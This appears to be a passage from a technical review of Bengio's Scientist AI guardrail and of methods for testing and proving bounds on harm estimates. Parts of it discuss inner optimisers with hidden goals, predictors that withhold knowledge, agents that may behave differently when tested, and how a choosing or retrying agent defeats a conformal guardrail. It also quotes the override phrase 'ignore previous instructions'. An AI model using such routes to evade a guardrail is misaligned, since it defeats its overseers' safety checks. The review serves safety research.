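The paper answers several objections, two of which bear directly on the theorem. One concerns *inner optimisers*, parts of a trained network that pursue a goal the training objective did not specify. Predicting a complicated world well may require something like planning, so selecting for accuracy alone might produce a planner with its own goals.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the origin of the errors does not matter. An inner optimiser can do harm through the guardrail only if Q differs from P_n in a coordinated way on safety-related queries, and the theorem's count includes such predictors. They add that a hidden plan would either appear in the Explainer's output, where people could notice it, or raise the loss.

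This reply is weaker than it looks because a single inner optimiser can cause many errors. Its hidden goal could produce all 10,000 misjudgements in the chatbot example while the network answered everything else correctly and kept its loss low. The theorem covers this case, but only through the values of R_shell and C_bad, and the calculation, which assumes independent errors, doesn't estimate how common such networks are.

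The other objection concerns eliciting latent knowledge, since Q might represent a hazard internally but still output a low risk estimate. Bengio and colleagues answer that Q must reason through explicit statements in ordinary language and assign probabilities to them. Training penalises an explanation whose steps do not support its conclusion. They admit that this solves only part of the problem, because a network may encode information that it cannot express in words. They argue that the theorem doesn't require a full solution, since it limits harmful errors whatever information the network encodes.

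In his earlier talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. That distinction may not matter for a guardrail against rare harms, because the estimated probability of catastrophe is usually close to zero. A predictor that withholds knowledge of a hazard may therefore give the same number as one that lies about it.

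### Criticism from outside and uses beyond the theorem

Some criticism of Scientist AI that predates the 2026 paper still applies. The post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the proposal lacks a thorough account of what would follow if it succeeded, and predicts that it would run into the same alignment failures as AI agents. It also questions, on practical and theoretical grounds, whether Bengio's method would produce the intended system. The theorem partly answers the first objection by giving conditions under which the predictor itself is unlikely to be dangerous, but it does not cover agents that developers build on top of the predictor. LawZero also excludes deliberate misuse and one-off honest mistakes from the argument.

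Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. Q would then receive queries from agents that might look for actions whose risk Q underestimates. Bengio and colleagues' theorem does not cover such adversarial queries, or deployments in which several predictors interact. The researchers do expect some protection from the way Q handles text, because it receives an instruction such as "ignore previous instructions" only as a record that somebody wrote those words.

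Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, treat the predictor as one safeguard among several. In their example, an agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and separate software compares these estimates with preset limits. Other controls restrict the agent's permissions, verify the target of its actions and monitor what it does. Some of these controls would still work if the predictor missed a hazard. For example, an agent without permission to touch the chlorine supply cannot raise the dose to a harmful level, whatever probability Q gives.

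## How well learned estimates of harm can be tested

LawZero's argument assumes that Q converges to the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for the open world. Testers can instead compare Q with outcomes, but an outcome shows only whether harm occurred, not how probable it was. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on forecasting yes-or-no events, treats their true probabilities as unobservable. If Q assigns a probability of 0.021 to an overdose at the waterworks and none occurs, the estimate may still have been far too low. Testers therefore have to judge many estimates together.

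### Calibration and scoring rules

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Testers sort the predictions into bins by their stated probability and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |f_b − q_b|

where bin b holds n_b of the N predictions, q_b is their average stated probability and f_b is the share of cases in which the event occurred. For example, suppose a guardrail gives 9,000 actions a risk of 0.01 and another 1,000 a risk of 0.2. If 1% of the low-risk actions and 30% of the high-risk ones cause harm, the gaps are 0 and 0.1, and the ECE is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

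A predictor can have an ECE of zero and still be useless. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a guardrail that gives every action a risk of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the actions apart. Statisticians therefore distinguish calibration from *sharpness*, as *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) notes, and use *proper scoring rules* to assess both at once. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

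p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is lowest when q = p, so a predictor does best by giving the true probability. But the Brier score hardly registers mistakes about rare events. Giving a probability of 0 to an event with a true probability of 0.0001 adds only 0.00000001 to the expected score.

### Errors that an average hides

An estimator can also be well calibrated on average but very wrong on a small class of inputs. Suppose Q estimates a risk of 0.001 for each of a million actions. The estimate is right for all but 100 of them, which involve an unfamiliar chemical and have a true risk of 0.5. We would expect about 1,050 harms instead of 1,000, so the ECE is only about 0.00005, even though Q's estimate is 500 times too low for the most dangerous actions. If the ordinary actions were slightly safer than Q estimates, with a true risk of 0.00095, the two errors would cancel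 and the ECE would be almost zero.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of software that detects malicious instructions in an AI system's input, also cites the general problem that a low ECE does not limit the resulting risk, because ECE does not depend on where in the range of scores the errors lie. Testers can measure calibration separately for each dangerous class, but only if they have thought of the class and have examples of it.

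### Measured calibration of current models

Language models already produce informative probabilities for future events. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) compared forecasting methods on 4,974 questions. The best single language model had a Brier score of 0.095, while answering 50% every time would score 0.25. A calibrated external forecast did better, at 0.076, and combining it with the language models lowered the score to 0.073.

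*Guard models*, which classify text as safe or harmful, are closer to the guardrail that LawZero wants to build. Studies of them usually compare a model's confidence in its verdicts with the share that are correct. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for users' prompts and 11.4% for models' responses. On prompts designed to get around safety training, the guard model WildGuard had a high F1 score (a combined measure of missed harms and false alarms) of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%.

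Newer models do better on familiar kinds of data. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that outputs only a label had an ECE of 4.3%. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all confidence scores with a single fitted number, reduced this to 1.5%. A guard that reasons before answering was much harder to adjust, because 99.8% of its scores were zero or one. When false alarms were limited to 1%, its recall, the share of harmful cases it catches, fell to about a tenth of its previous level.

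*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 8.75% for the best-calibrated guard model on held-out benchmarks. It also counts wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence, which matter more for a guardrail than average ECE. Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers, made many more of these errors than the best-calibrated model.

Estimates are less well calibrated on data unlike the training data. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate whether another guardrail's decision is correct. On such data, the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) was 20.6%, though the models still ranked decisions well. A good ranking can help operators decide which actions to review first, but enforcing a limit such as one in a thousand requires accurate probabilities. Even an ECE of 1.5% is 15,000 times as large as a risk of one in a million.

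None of these results concerns Scientist AI, and LawZero's research page listed no calibration measurements for its predictor in late November 2026. The only experiments on the page tested whether existing language models could detect changes to their own internal activity.

### Three million trials for one in a million

For small risks, the number of trials becomes the main difficulty. Suppose each trial independently causes harm with probability p. The probability of no harm in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is about e^(−np) for small p. This falls to 5% when np = ln 20, or about 3. After n harm-free trials, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore about

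3/n

Supporting a claim that the risk is at most one in a million takes about three million harm-free trials. If one trial causes harm, the upper bound on the risk after n trials rises to about 4.7/n, so the testers need about 4.7 million trials in total.

Even a one-in-a-million failure rate may be too high for a widely used system. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day. Showing that failures average less than one a day would take about 7.5 billion harm-free trials, or three days of traffic. The research agenda of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out that small benchmarks cannot directly measure misbehaviour this rare.

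Large underestimates are easier to detect. If Q gives an estimate of one in a million when the true risk is one in 10,000, about 30,000 trials have a 95% chance of producing at least one harm. But each trial must test an action to which Q gave that estimate, and the testers must be able to recognise the harm when it happens.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble deployment. Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios 3,000 times each, and each scenario either always causes harm or never does. The three million runs then amount to only 1,000 independent trials, which support a bound of 0.3%. Harm-free trials are also weak evidence of safety in deployment if an agent recognises the test and behaves differently.

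A model of how harm happens can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to show that the harm is unlikely. Suppose an overdose requires two valves to fail, and 3,000 tests of each valve produce no failures. Each valve's failure probability is then below about 0.001, and if the failures are independent, the probability of both is below one in a million. This takes 6,000 tests instead of three million, although the confidence that both bounds hold is only about 90%. Scientist AI could similarly reach a correct small estimate by reasoning from known causes. The estimate would then depend on the assumption that the failures are independent. A power cut affecting both valves would violate that assumption, and testing the valves separately would not reveal the problem.

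### Rare outputs of a language model

Researchers have more control when the rare event is an output of a model they can run. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most predictable answer to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when it gave 10,000 random answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

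To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For example, if an answer has probability 0.00001 in the original model and 0.1 in the unsafe version, its weight is 0.0001. Among 500 samples it appears about 50 times, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.0001/500 = 0.00001. In their experiments, this needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. However, rewording a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how often the model will give harmful answers in deployment.

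Liu, Didier and colleagues sample from the original model instead. They pause partly written answers, copy those that seem to be heading towards harm, and reweight the answers so that the estimate stays correct on average. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a test set to the much larger number of queries expected in deployment.

Both sampling methods rely on an automatic judge to decide which answers are harmful. If one answer in a million is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will produce about a hundred false alarms for every harmful answer.

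### Estimates from a network's weights

Sampling only finds a rare behaviour if some sample triggers it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to estimate the probability of rare behaviours from the network's internal structure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how often a model will choose a given token (a word or part of one) as its next output, using three small language models and eight kinds of random input. The chosen tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which Wu and Hilton measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

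One method splits the network's internal activity on each input into two uncorrelated parts, then recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns n samples into n² artificial ones. The method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton think methods that do not search for a triggering input could still be useful, because some inputs are practically impossible to find. One example is an input that makes a network computing a cryptographic hash give a chosen output. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the hash's output as random.

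They scored each estimate q against the true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

which depends only on the ratio of the two. An estimate 100 times too low costs about 94, while one 100 times too high costs about 3.6. The choice of score affects which method looks best. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found on the same benchmark that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of likelier steps, much as six steps with probability 0.1 make one in a million. It was less biased than recombination, but recombination won when the score punished underestimates heavily. A guardrail against catastrophe might reasonably prefer the biased method.

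ARC's latest method (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*) estimates a network's average output without running any inputs through it. It starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the approximate averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of the network's activity. Wu and colleagues compared it with sampling on simple networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. With computation equivalent to about 5,700 samples, sampling is useless for probabilities well below one in 5,700. With the same computation, the new method had a relative error under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that.

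But the networks had random weights, as networks do before training. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that the statistics the method leaves out can become much more important in a trained network. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, acknowledges in *Returning to ARC* (August 2026) that nobody can predict, by analysing GPT-5.6's workings, how often it solves simple random mathematics problems. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

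*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes training models until their estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low. If ARC's research succeeds, developers could estimate how often a network produces a specified output on a specified distribution of inputs, such as how often Q gives a risk below 0.001. To estimate how often Q is wrong to give so low a risk, they would also need a model of which actions cause harm.

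### Conformal prediction and an agent that chooses

*Conformal prediction* can add a frequency guarantee to any estimator, even a bad one. Suppose the waterworks has records of 99 harmful actions that were not used to train Q, and the operators want the guardrail to miss at most 5% of harmful actions. They set the threshold at the fifth-lowest of Q's risk estimates for those 99 actions, and the guardrail blocks every action whose estimate is at or above it.

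The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that the recorded actions and the next harmful action are equally likely to occur in any order. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. If no two estimates are equal, the next harmful action is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It gets past the guardrail only if it takes one of the five lowest places, so the probability of a miss is 5%. Ties can only lower this probability. With n records and a threshold at the kth lowest estimate, the probability of a miss is at most k/(n + 1).

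The guarantee holds even if Q is inaccurate, but a poor Q will make the threshold low, and the guardrail will then block many harmless actions. The guarantee is also only an average over all harmful actions, so the 5% that get through could include every action of the deadliest kind. Guaranteeing a very low miss rate takes a lot of data. A rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 recorded harmful actions.

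An agent that selects its actions breaks exchangeability. Suppose the guardrail misses exactly 5% of typical harmful actions, and an agent has 100 harmful ways to reach its goal, with independent risk estimates. If the agent submits the action with the lowest estimate, the probability that it gets past the guardrail is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. An agent without access to Q has the same chance of success if it can try the actions one after another until the guardrail allows one.

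If the agent can choose among at most 100 actions, each typical of the records, the operators can keep the total probability of a miss to 5% by limiting the miss rate to 0.05% per action, which requires at least 1,999 records. But a capable agent can also invent actions unlike any in the records, and the ranking argument gives no bound for those. Recalibrating on the agent's own proposals helps only as long as the agent keeps choosing in the same way, and a new threshold may change what the agent proposes.

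## Proofs about a transition model estimated from data

A proof about a Markov model takes the transition probabilities as given, but for most real systems engineers have to estimate them. Suppose they watch the three-state machine for 1,000 working steps and record 1 harm, 99 safe finishes and 900 continuations. The observed frequencies are 0.001, 0.099 and 0.9, but a machine with somewhat different probabilities could easily have produced the same record.

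### Three statements from one dataset

The simplest learned world model uses the observed frequencies as probabilities. In this model, the probability of eventual harm is exactly 1%, the same as the share of harmful endings in the data.

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior over all machines of this kind. A uniform prior treats every combination of the three probabilities as equally likely. It affects the estimate in the same way as adding one harmful and one safe imaginary ending to the data, so the posterior mean of the risk is (1 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 2%.

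A statistician might instead compute an upper confidence bound. If each ending is harmful with probability x, the chance of seeing at most one harm in 100 endings is

(1 − x)^100 + 100x(1 − x)^99

This falls to 5% when x is about 0.047, so the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 4.7%.

The 1% figure is proved for the fitted model, not the real machine, so only an arithmetic mistake could make it false.

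Starting from the uniform prior and given this record, the probability that the machine causes harm on its next task is 2%. This figure already allows for uncertainty about the machine. If a factory produced machines according to that prior, about 2% of those with this record would cause harm on their next task. A different prior would give a different figure. Another common choice, which adds half an ending of each kind, gives 1.5%.

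The 4.7% figure does concern the real machine. The procedure behind it gives a correct bound for at least 95% of datasets, whatever the true risk is, but it may fail for this one. If the true risk is 6%, the bound is false, although a machine with that risk has at most one harm in 100 endings only about 1.5% of the time. The 95% figure would be wrong if the endings were not independent, or if the engineers had kept collecting data until the result looked good.

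### Adding the failure rate to the risk

Suppose a regulator lets the machine perform a task only if the 95% bound is at most 4.7%. Before anyone collects the data, how likely is it that the machine will get permission and then cause harm? As in the Bayesian guardrail's limit of δ + nC, the failure rate and the bound add up, so the probability is at most

0.05 + 0.047 = 0.097

For a single machine and a limit fixed in advance, a more careful argument reduces this to the larger of the two numbers, 5%. If the machine's risk is above the limit, it gets permission at most 5% of the time, and if its risk is below the limit, it causes harm at most 4.7% of the time. But engineers often use the same data to choose how the machine will behave. The true risk then varies with the dataset and may be highest when the bound fails, so they need the sum of the two numbers.

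In either case, a bound of one in a million at 95% confidence does not limit the overall chance of harm to one in a million. For that, the bound's failure rate would also have to be about one in a million, rather than 5%. That requires more data, but not impossibly more. About 29 million harm-free endings, instead of three million, would keep the sum of the failure rate and the risk to one in a million, with half allotted to each.

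The regulator also cannot infer from the confidence level what share of approved machines are safe. If a company submits 1,000 machines that all have a true risk of 6%, about 15 will pass, and the bound will be false for every machine that passes.

### Intervals around every transition

Early work on learning models for model checkers relied on fitted frequencies. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*, learned even the list of states from a system's recorded inputs and outputs. Their algorithm arranges the records in a tree, merges points from which the system seems to behave alike, and turns the remaining counts into probabilities. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, compared model learning with simply running the system many times and counting. They found that learning a model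 might be less effective in the same amount of time, but that a learned model is still useful when people cannot write one by hand.

A guarantee has to allow for errors in the frequencies. The general method has three steps:

1. Count how often each action in each state led to each next state.
2. Use the counts to put a confidence interval around every transition probability.
3. Prove a bound for the worst model whose probabilities all lie within the intervals.

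The second step produces an *interval Markov decision process*. To find the worst case, a program runs value iteration using the most harmful probabilities that the intervals allow. If every interval contains its true probability, the resulting bound holds for the real system. To be 95% confident that they all do, engineers divide the allowed 5% chance of error among the intervals.

For the three-state machine, the worst case combines the highest plausible probability of harm with the lowest plausible probability of a safe finish. If each of these limits has a failure rate of 2.5%, they are about 0.00556 and 0.0812, and the bound on eventual harm is

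0.00556/(0.00556 + 0.0812)

or about 6.4%. This is higher than 4.7% because the method guards against two estimates being wrong at once.

The type of interval can matter far more. Many of these methods use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives every transition an interval of the same width. With the same data and failure rates, each limit is about 0.043 from the observed frequency. This margin is small compared with a probability of 0.9 but is 43 times the observed frequency of harm. The worst-case bound rises to 44%.

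The proof is the usual certificate check, except that the inequality must hold for all probabilities in the intervals. The bound therefore also covers a machine whose probabilities change from step to step, as long as they stay within the intervals.

### Sample sizes and tightness in finite models

*Statistical model checking* estimates the probability of an event by simulating a system. Its guarantees are often *probably approximately correct* (PAC), meaning that the reported range contains the true value for at least a chosen share of datasets. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) describe their algorithm in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* as the first practical one with PAC guarantees for the probability that an event eventually occurs in a Markov decision process.

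Their algorithm computes a lower limit on the probability of each observed transition. These limits add up to less than 1, and the algorithm assigns the leftover probability to the worst outcome for an upper bound on harm, or to the best outcome for a lower bound. In one of their examples, an action leads to a target or a dead end with equal probability. After five observations, four of them dead ends, the upper bound on reaching the target is 0.68. After 500 observations, the bounds can tighten to about 0.45 and 0.55. The 2014 method by Brázdil and colleagues would need more than a billion steps before it could first update its bounds.

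Ashok's team ran the algorithm for 30 minutes on each of 16 benchmarks, which had between 7 and about 83,000 states. The results depended heavily on what the algorithm knew in advance:

| Prior knowledge | Gap between upper and lower bounds after 30 minutes |
|---|---|
| Number of possible next states for each action | Below 0.01 on 15 of 16 benchmarks |
| Only a minimum size for transition probabilities | Below 0.1 on 6 of 16, and still 1 (no information) on 5 |

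Even a gap of 0.01 is far too wide to establish a risk of one in a million, except on the benchmarks where the algorithm found the exact value.

In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) update their intervals as data arrive, so that engineers can stop at any time and use the safest strategy for the current model. They try both Hoeffding and Bayesian intervals. The Bayesian intervals in effect add imaginary observations, with unspecified outcomes, to the real ones. With the paper's standard settings and the three-state machine's data, there are ten imaginary observations. The worst case counts them all as harm, which gives a bound of (1 + 10)/(100 + 10), or 10%. This bound has no confidence level, because the interval isn't guaranteed to contain the true probability for any given share of datasets.

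In tests on problems such as aircraft collision avoidance and betting games, strategies based on point estimates tended to do worse on the true system than the learned model had predicted. The interval methods were usually but not always conservative. Intervals are useful in practice because an error in a fitted model can make a strategy look best.

### Abstractions of continuous systems

For a drone or a satellite, engineers first have to turn a continuous range of positions and speeds into a finite list of states. Badings, Romao and colleagues do this in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023) for systems whose equations of motion are linear and known, but whose random disturbances have an unknown distribution. They divide the space of positions and speeds into regions and treat each as a state. Each action aims for the centre of a region,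 and the disturbance pushes the system off target. They count how many of the recorded disturbances would land the system in each region, and use the counts to compute an interval for the probability of each transition.

The intervals come from the *scenario approach*, a method for making decisions from samples with a known risk of error. They are much tighter than Hoeffding intervals for probabilities near 0 or 1, and slightly wider near one half. The tighter intervals suit safety problems, where the important probabilities are often small.

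In one experiment by Badings and colleagues, a simulated drone had to reach a goal through turbulence without hitting obstacles. The model had 25,515 regions. They started with 25 disturbance samples and kept doubling the number. With 3,200 samples, they could guarantee a success rate of at least 75%. When they used fitted frequencies instead of intervals, the drone succeeded much less often in simulation than the model predicted. With intervals, it always succeeded at least as often as guaranteed.

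However, each of the drone's intervals had a confidence level of only 99%. With thousands of intervals, the 1% failure rates add up to far more than 1, so the theorem gives no confidence in the model as a whole. The evidence that the drone's guarantee was sound comes from the simulations.

For a satellite docking problem, Badings and colleagues aimed for 95% confidence in the whole model. The model had more than six million distinct intervals, so each could have only about an 8 in a billion chance of being wrong. Using 3,200 samples, they guaranteed a success rate of at least 56%, compared with 74% in simulation. They had deliberately made the disturbances strong, which lowered both figures. The model has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, and the guarantee allows up to a 44% chance of failure, so the chance of failure over both the data and the flight is at most 49%.

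The satellite's model had 158,125 regions and about 339 million transitions. With 20,000 samples, the basic version of the method ran out of memory, so the analysis required a version that merged similar states. A later paper, *A Stability-Based Abstraction Framework for Reach-Avoid Control of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2024), describes a way to shrink such models by up to 90% with little loss of performance. The method first adds a simple controller that steadies the system, which leaves fewer actions to model.

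Another gap in the 2023 method is that it assigns a probability of zero to any region where no sample landed. For the satellite, the formula for the intervals would allow such a region a probability of up to about 0.9%. The worst case could therefore leave out an unsafe region that the satellite rarely enters.

*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a way to build interval models when the equations of motion are unknown and nonlinear. The method requires a known upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of those equations, and uses it to enlarge the set of regions the system might reach, so it can include transitions that no sample showed. The bound has to come from outside the data, because a finite sample cannot rule out a sudden jump between two observed points.

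### Looking at the data more than once

If a bound is too loose, engineers tend to collect more data and try again, which can invalidate the confidence level. A 95% interval after 100 observations and another after 200 each miss the true value at most 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of them misses it can be higher. If the engineers stop as soon as the result looks good, they are more likely to stop when the data are misleading.

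Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found this mistake in most earlier work on learned Markov models, including the proofs by Suilen's team and the 2023 proofs by Badings's team. They show that if observations continue forever, some transition probabilities are certain to fall outside their standard intervals at some point. The intervals in existing programs based on Hoeffding's inequality are so wide that the team could not find a case in which those programs reliably went wrong. The proofs are still invalid, and tighter intervals leave less margin for such mistakes.

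Ashok's team had avoided the problem in theory by halving the allowed failure rate in each round, so that the rates never add up to more than the total allowed. But their original code did not divide the rate properly, and Kueffner's team had to correct it before making comparisons.

A better solution is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with the stated confidence, all contain the true risk, however long the data collection lasts. Engineers can build one by comparing a Bayesian predictor that has a uniform prior with every possible value of the risk. They reject a value if the predictor ever gives the observed data at least 20 times the probability that the value gives them. By Ville's inequality, the chance that they ever reject the true value is at most 5%. This holds even for a poor prior, because the prior affects only how quickly the interval shrinks.

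For the three-state machine's 100 endings, this method gives an upper bound of about 9.5%, roughly twice the 4.7% for a sample size fixed in advance, but it lets the engineers stop sampling whenever they like. In large models, the method can reduce the total data needed. Kueffner and colleagues needed about 50 times fewer samples on average with it than with the corrected version of Ashok's algorithm, partly because they could update their bounds after every observation and concentrate on the states that mattered.

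### Missing states, memory and change

All these guarantees assume that the list of states is complete, that the present state contains everything relevant to the next step, and that the system stays as it was when the engineers collected the data. If any of these assumptions is false, more observations of the same kind do not restore the guarantees.

**Missing states and transitions.** Suppose the three-state machine has a tiny chance of restarting at each step after it reaches the "safely finished" state. It will keep restarting, with at least some risk of harm each time, until it causes harm. The true probability of eventual harm is therefore 1, however small the chance of a restart, while the fitted model still gives 1%. The 1,000 working steps contain no information about restarts, because the engineers stopped watching when each task finished.

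Watching finished machines would help, but only with an extra assumption. If engineers know that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, about 6,900 observations without a restart give 99.9% confidence that restarts are impossible. Kueffner's team note that without such a minimum, or a known list of possible transitions, no finite sample can guarantee anything about eventual harm. Suilen's team also assume they know which transitions are possible. In practice, a person has to supply this knowledge, much as they would when writing a model by hand.

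**Memory.** The machine may also overheat after ten steps of work. Suppose its probability of harm is 0.001 at each of the first ten steps and 0.05 at every later step, while its probability of continuing stays at 0.9. The true risk of eventual harm is about 18%. If the engineers stop every test after ten steps, their data will fit the original three-state model, and more tests will only narrow the intervals around a wrong estimate. Running tests to completion would reveal the problem, but this is often impractical for systems that operate for years.

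A fuller model would include the temperature in the state, if the engineers can measure it. All the methods that Kueffner's team compare require the state to be visible at every moment. The drone and satellite models have a similar weakness. They assume that each disturbance is independent of the previous one, but in a storm one strong gust may make another more likely.

**Change after training.** The worst-case proof still holds if the probabilities change within their intervals, but not if they move outside them. Suilen and colleagues tested such changes by swapping the transition probabilities of a 30-state problem after 100 to 100,000 runs. Their Bayesian intervals can widen when new data conflict with old data, and they limited the weight that old data could accumulate. With this limit, their method was the only one in the comparison that found the best strategy both before and after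 the change. They left out PAC intervals because the PAC guarantee does not apply when the underlying probabilities change. The Bayesian method can therefore recover from a change, but it cannot guarantee safety while it is still learning about the change.

An agent can also cause such a shift by changing its own behaviour. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that trains mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. Existing estimates of a learned model's error often assume that the agent has explored everything or will keep visiting the same places. Delgrange wants the verifier to track how well the data cover each part of the model and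 to treat the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has gathered enough evidence.

The same paper proposes that a language model write new world models as the robot meets unfamiliar situations. The language model would write them in the input language of a model checker such as PRISM and use the errors and counterexamples the checker returns to correct them. This is a research agenda without experimental results. The checker could verify that a world model meets the specification, but it could not detect whether the model had left out the forklifts.

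## Proved bounds on a Bayesian posterior

Interval Markov models cover the worst transition probabilities that the data allow, while a Bayesian reasoner averages over all the possible ones. The prior, the data and the *likelihood* (the probability of the data under each theory) completely determine this average, so a verifier can prove bounds on it. Researchers have proved such bounds for small neural networks and for short programs that describe statistical models.

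### Bayesian neural networks as world models

A *Bayesian neural network* has a posterior distribution over its weights, whereas an ordinary trained network has one value for each weight. Each setting of the weights is one theory of how a system behaves, and the network's prediction is an average over all the settings.

In *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023) used Bayesian neural networks to model a puck that a controller pushes around obstacles. They proved lower bounds on the probability that the puck reaches a goal region in a limited number of steps without entering an unsafe region.

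Their method divides the possible positions and speeds into cells and works backwards from the goal, whose cells have the value 1. It computes the value of a cell one step earlier as follows:

1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior and widen each weight into a small interval. The result is a box of similar networks.
2. Use interval arithmetic to find a region that contains every next state that any network in the box could predict from any point in the cell, plus an allowance for random noise.
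3. Accept the box if every cell in that region already has a value of at least v.
4. After many draws, multiply v by the posterior probability of all the accepted boxes and by the probability that the noise stays within its allowance.

For example, if v is 0.9, the accepted boxes hold 0.95 of the posterior, and the noise stays within its allowance with probability 0.96, then the cell's value is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 0.82. Networks outside the accepted boxes count as failures, although many might also predict success.

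The puck's state is four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. The noise allowance covers 99% of the noise in each dimension, or 0.99^4 ≈ 0.96 of it overall. This factor applies at every step, so a cell ten steps from the goal cannot have a value above about 0.67, however good the controller is. A wider allowance would raise this limit, but it would also enlarge the region in step 2, so more boxes would be rejected.

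The network had one hidden layer of 50 neurons and about 550 weights. The team first trained a controller by reinforcement learning, then computed a second one that maximises the proved bound.

| Obstacles | Controller | Success in simulation | Average proved bound | Share of cells with a bound above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Learned | 78.9% | 21.2% | 63.9% |
| One | Maximised bound | 94% | 78.9% | 80.8% |
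| Three | Learned | 80.5% | 19.2% | 48.4% |
| Three | Maximised bound | 94% | 59.7% | 62.4% |
| Five triangles | Learned | 81.5% | 18.9% | 19.3% |
| Five triangles | Maximised bound | 100% | 71.0% | 91.0% |

The proved bounds are averages over all cells, so they can't be compared directly with the simulated success rates. An earlier version of the work, *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021), compared the two from the same starting cells. A simulated hovercraft reached its goal in all 100 runs, but the average proved bound was 66.8%. A controller chosen to raise the bound increased the average to 97.1%.

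### The posterior in the theorem

All these bounds take a posterior as given, but nobody can compute the exact posterior of even a 50-neuron network. For the results in the table, Wicker's team approximated it with *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC), a sampling method that approaches the exact posterior as the run gets longer. They kept 250 or 500 sampled networks. The theorem's bound is correct for that sample, but a sample this small can easily miss rare networks that predict a crash.

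*Variational inference* is faster but usually cruder. It approximates the posterior with the best fit from a simple family, such as bell-shaped distributions. On the one-obstacle course, it gave the learned controller an average bound of 39.9%, compared with 21.2% for HMC, although the controllers' success rates in simulation were similar. Wicker and colleagues explain that variational inference tends to underestimate uncertainty. Here its uncertainty was five to ten times lower than with HMC, so the less faithful approximation produced the higher bound.

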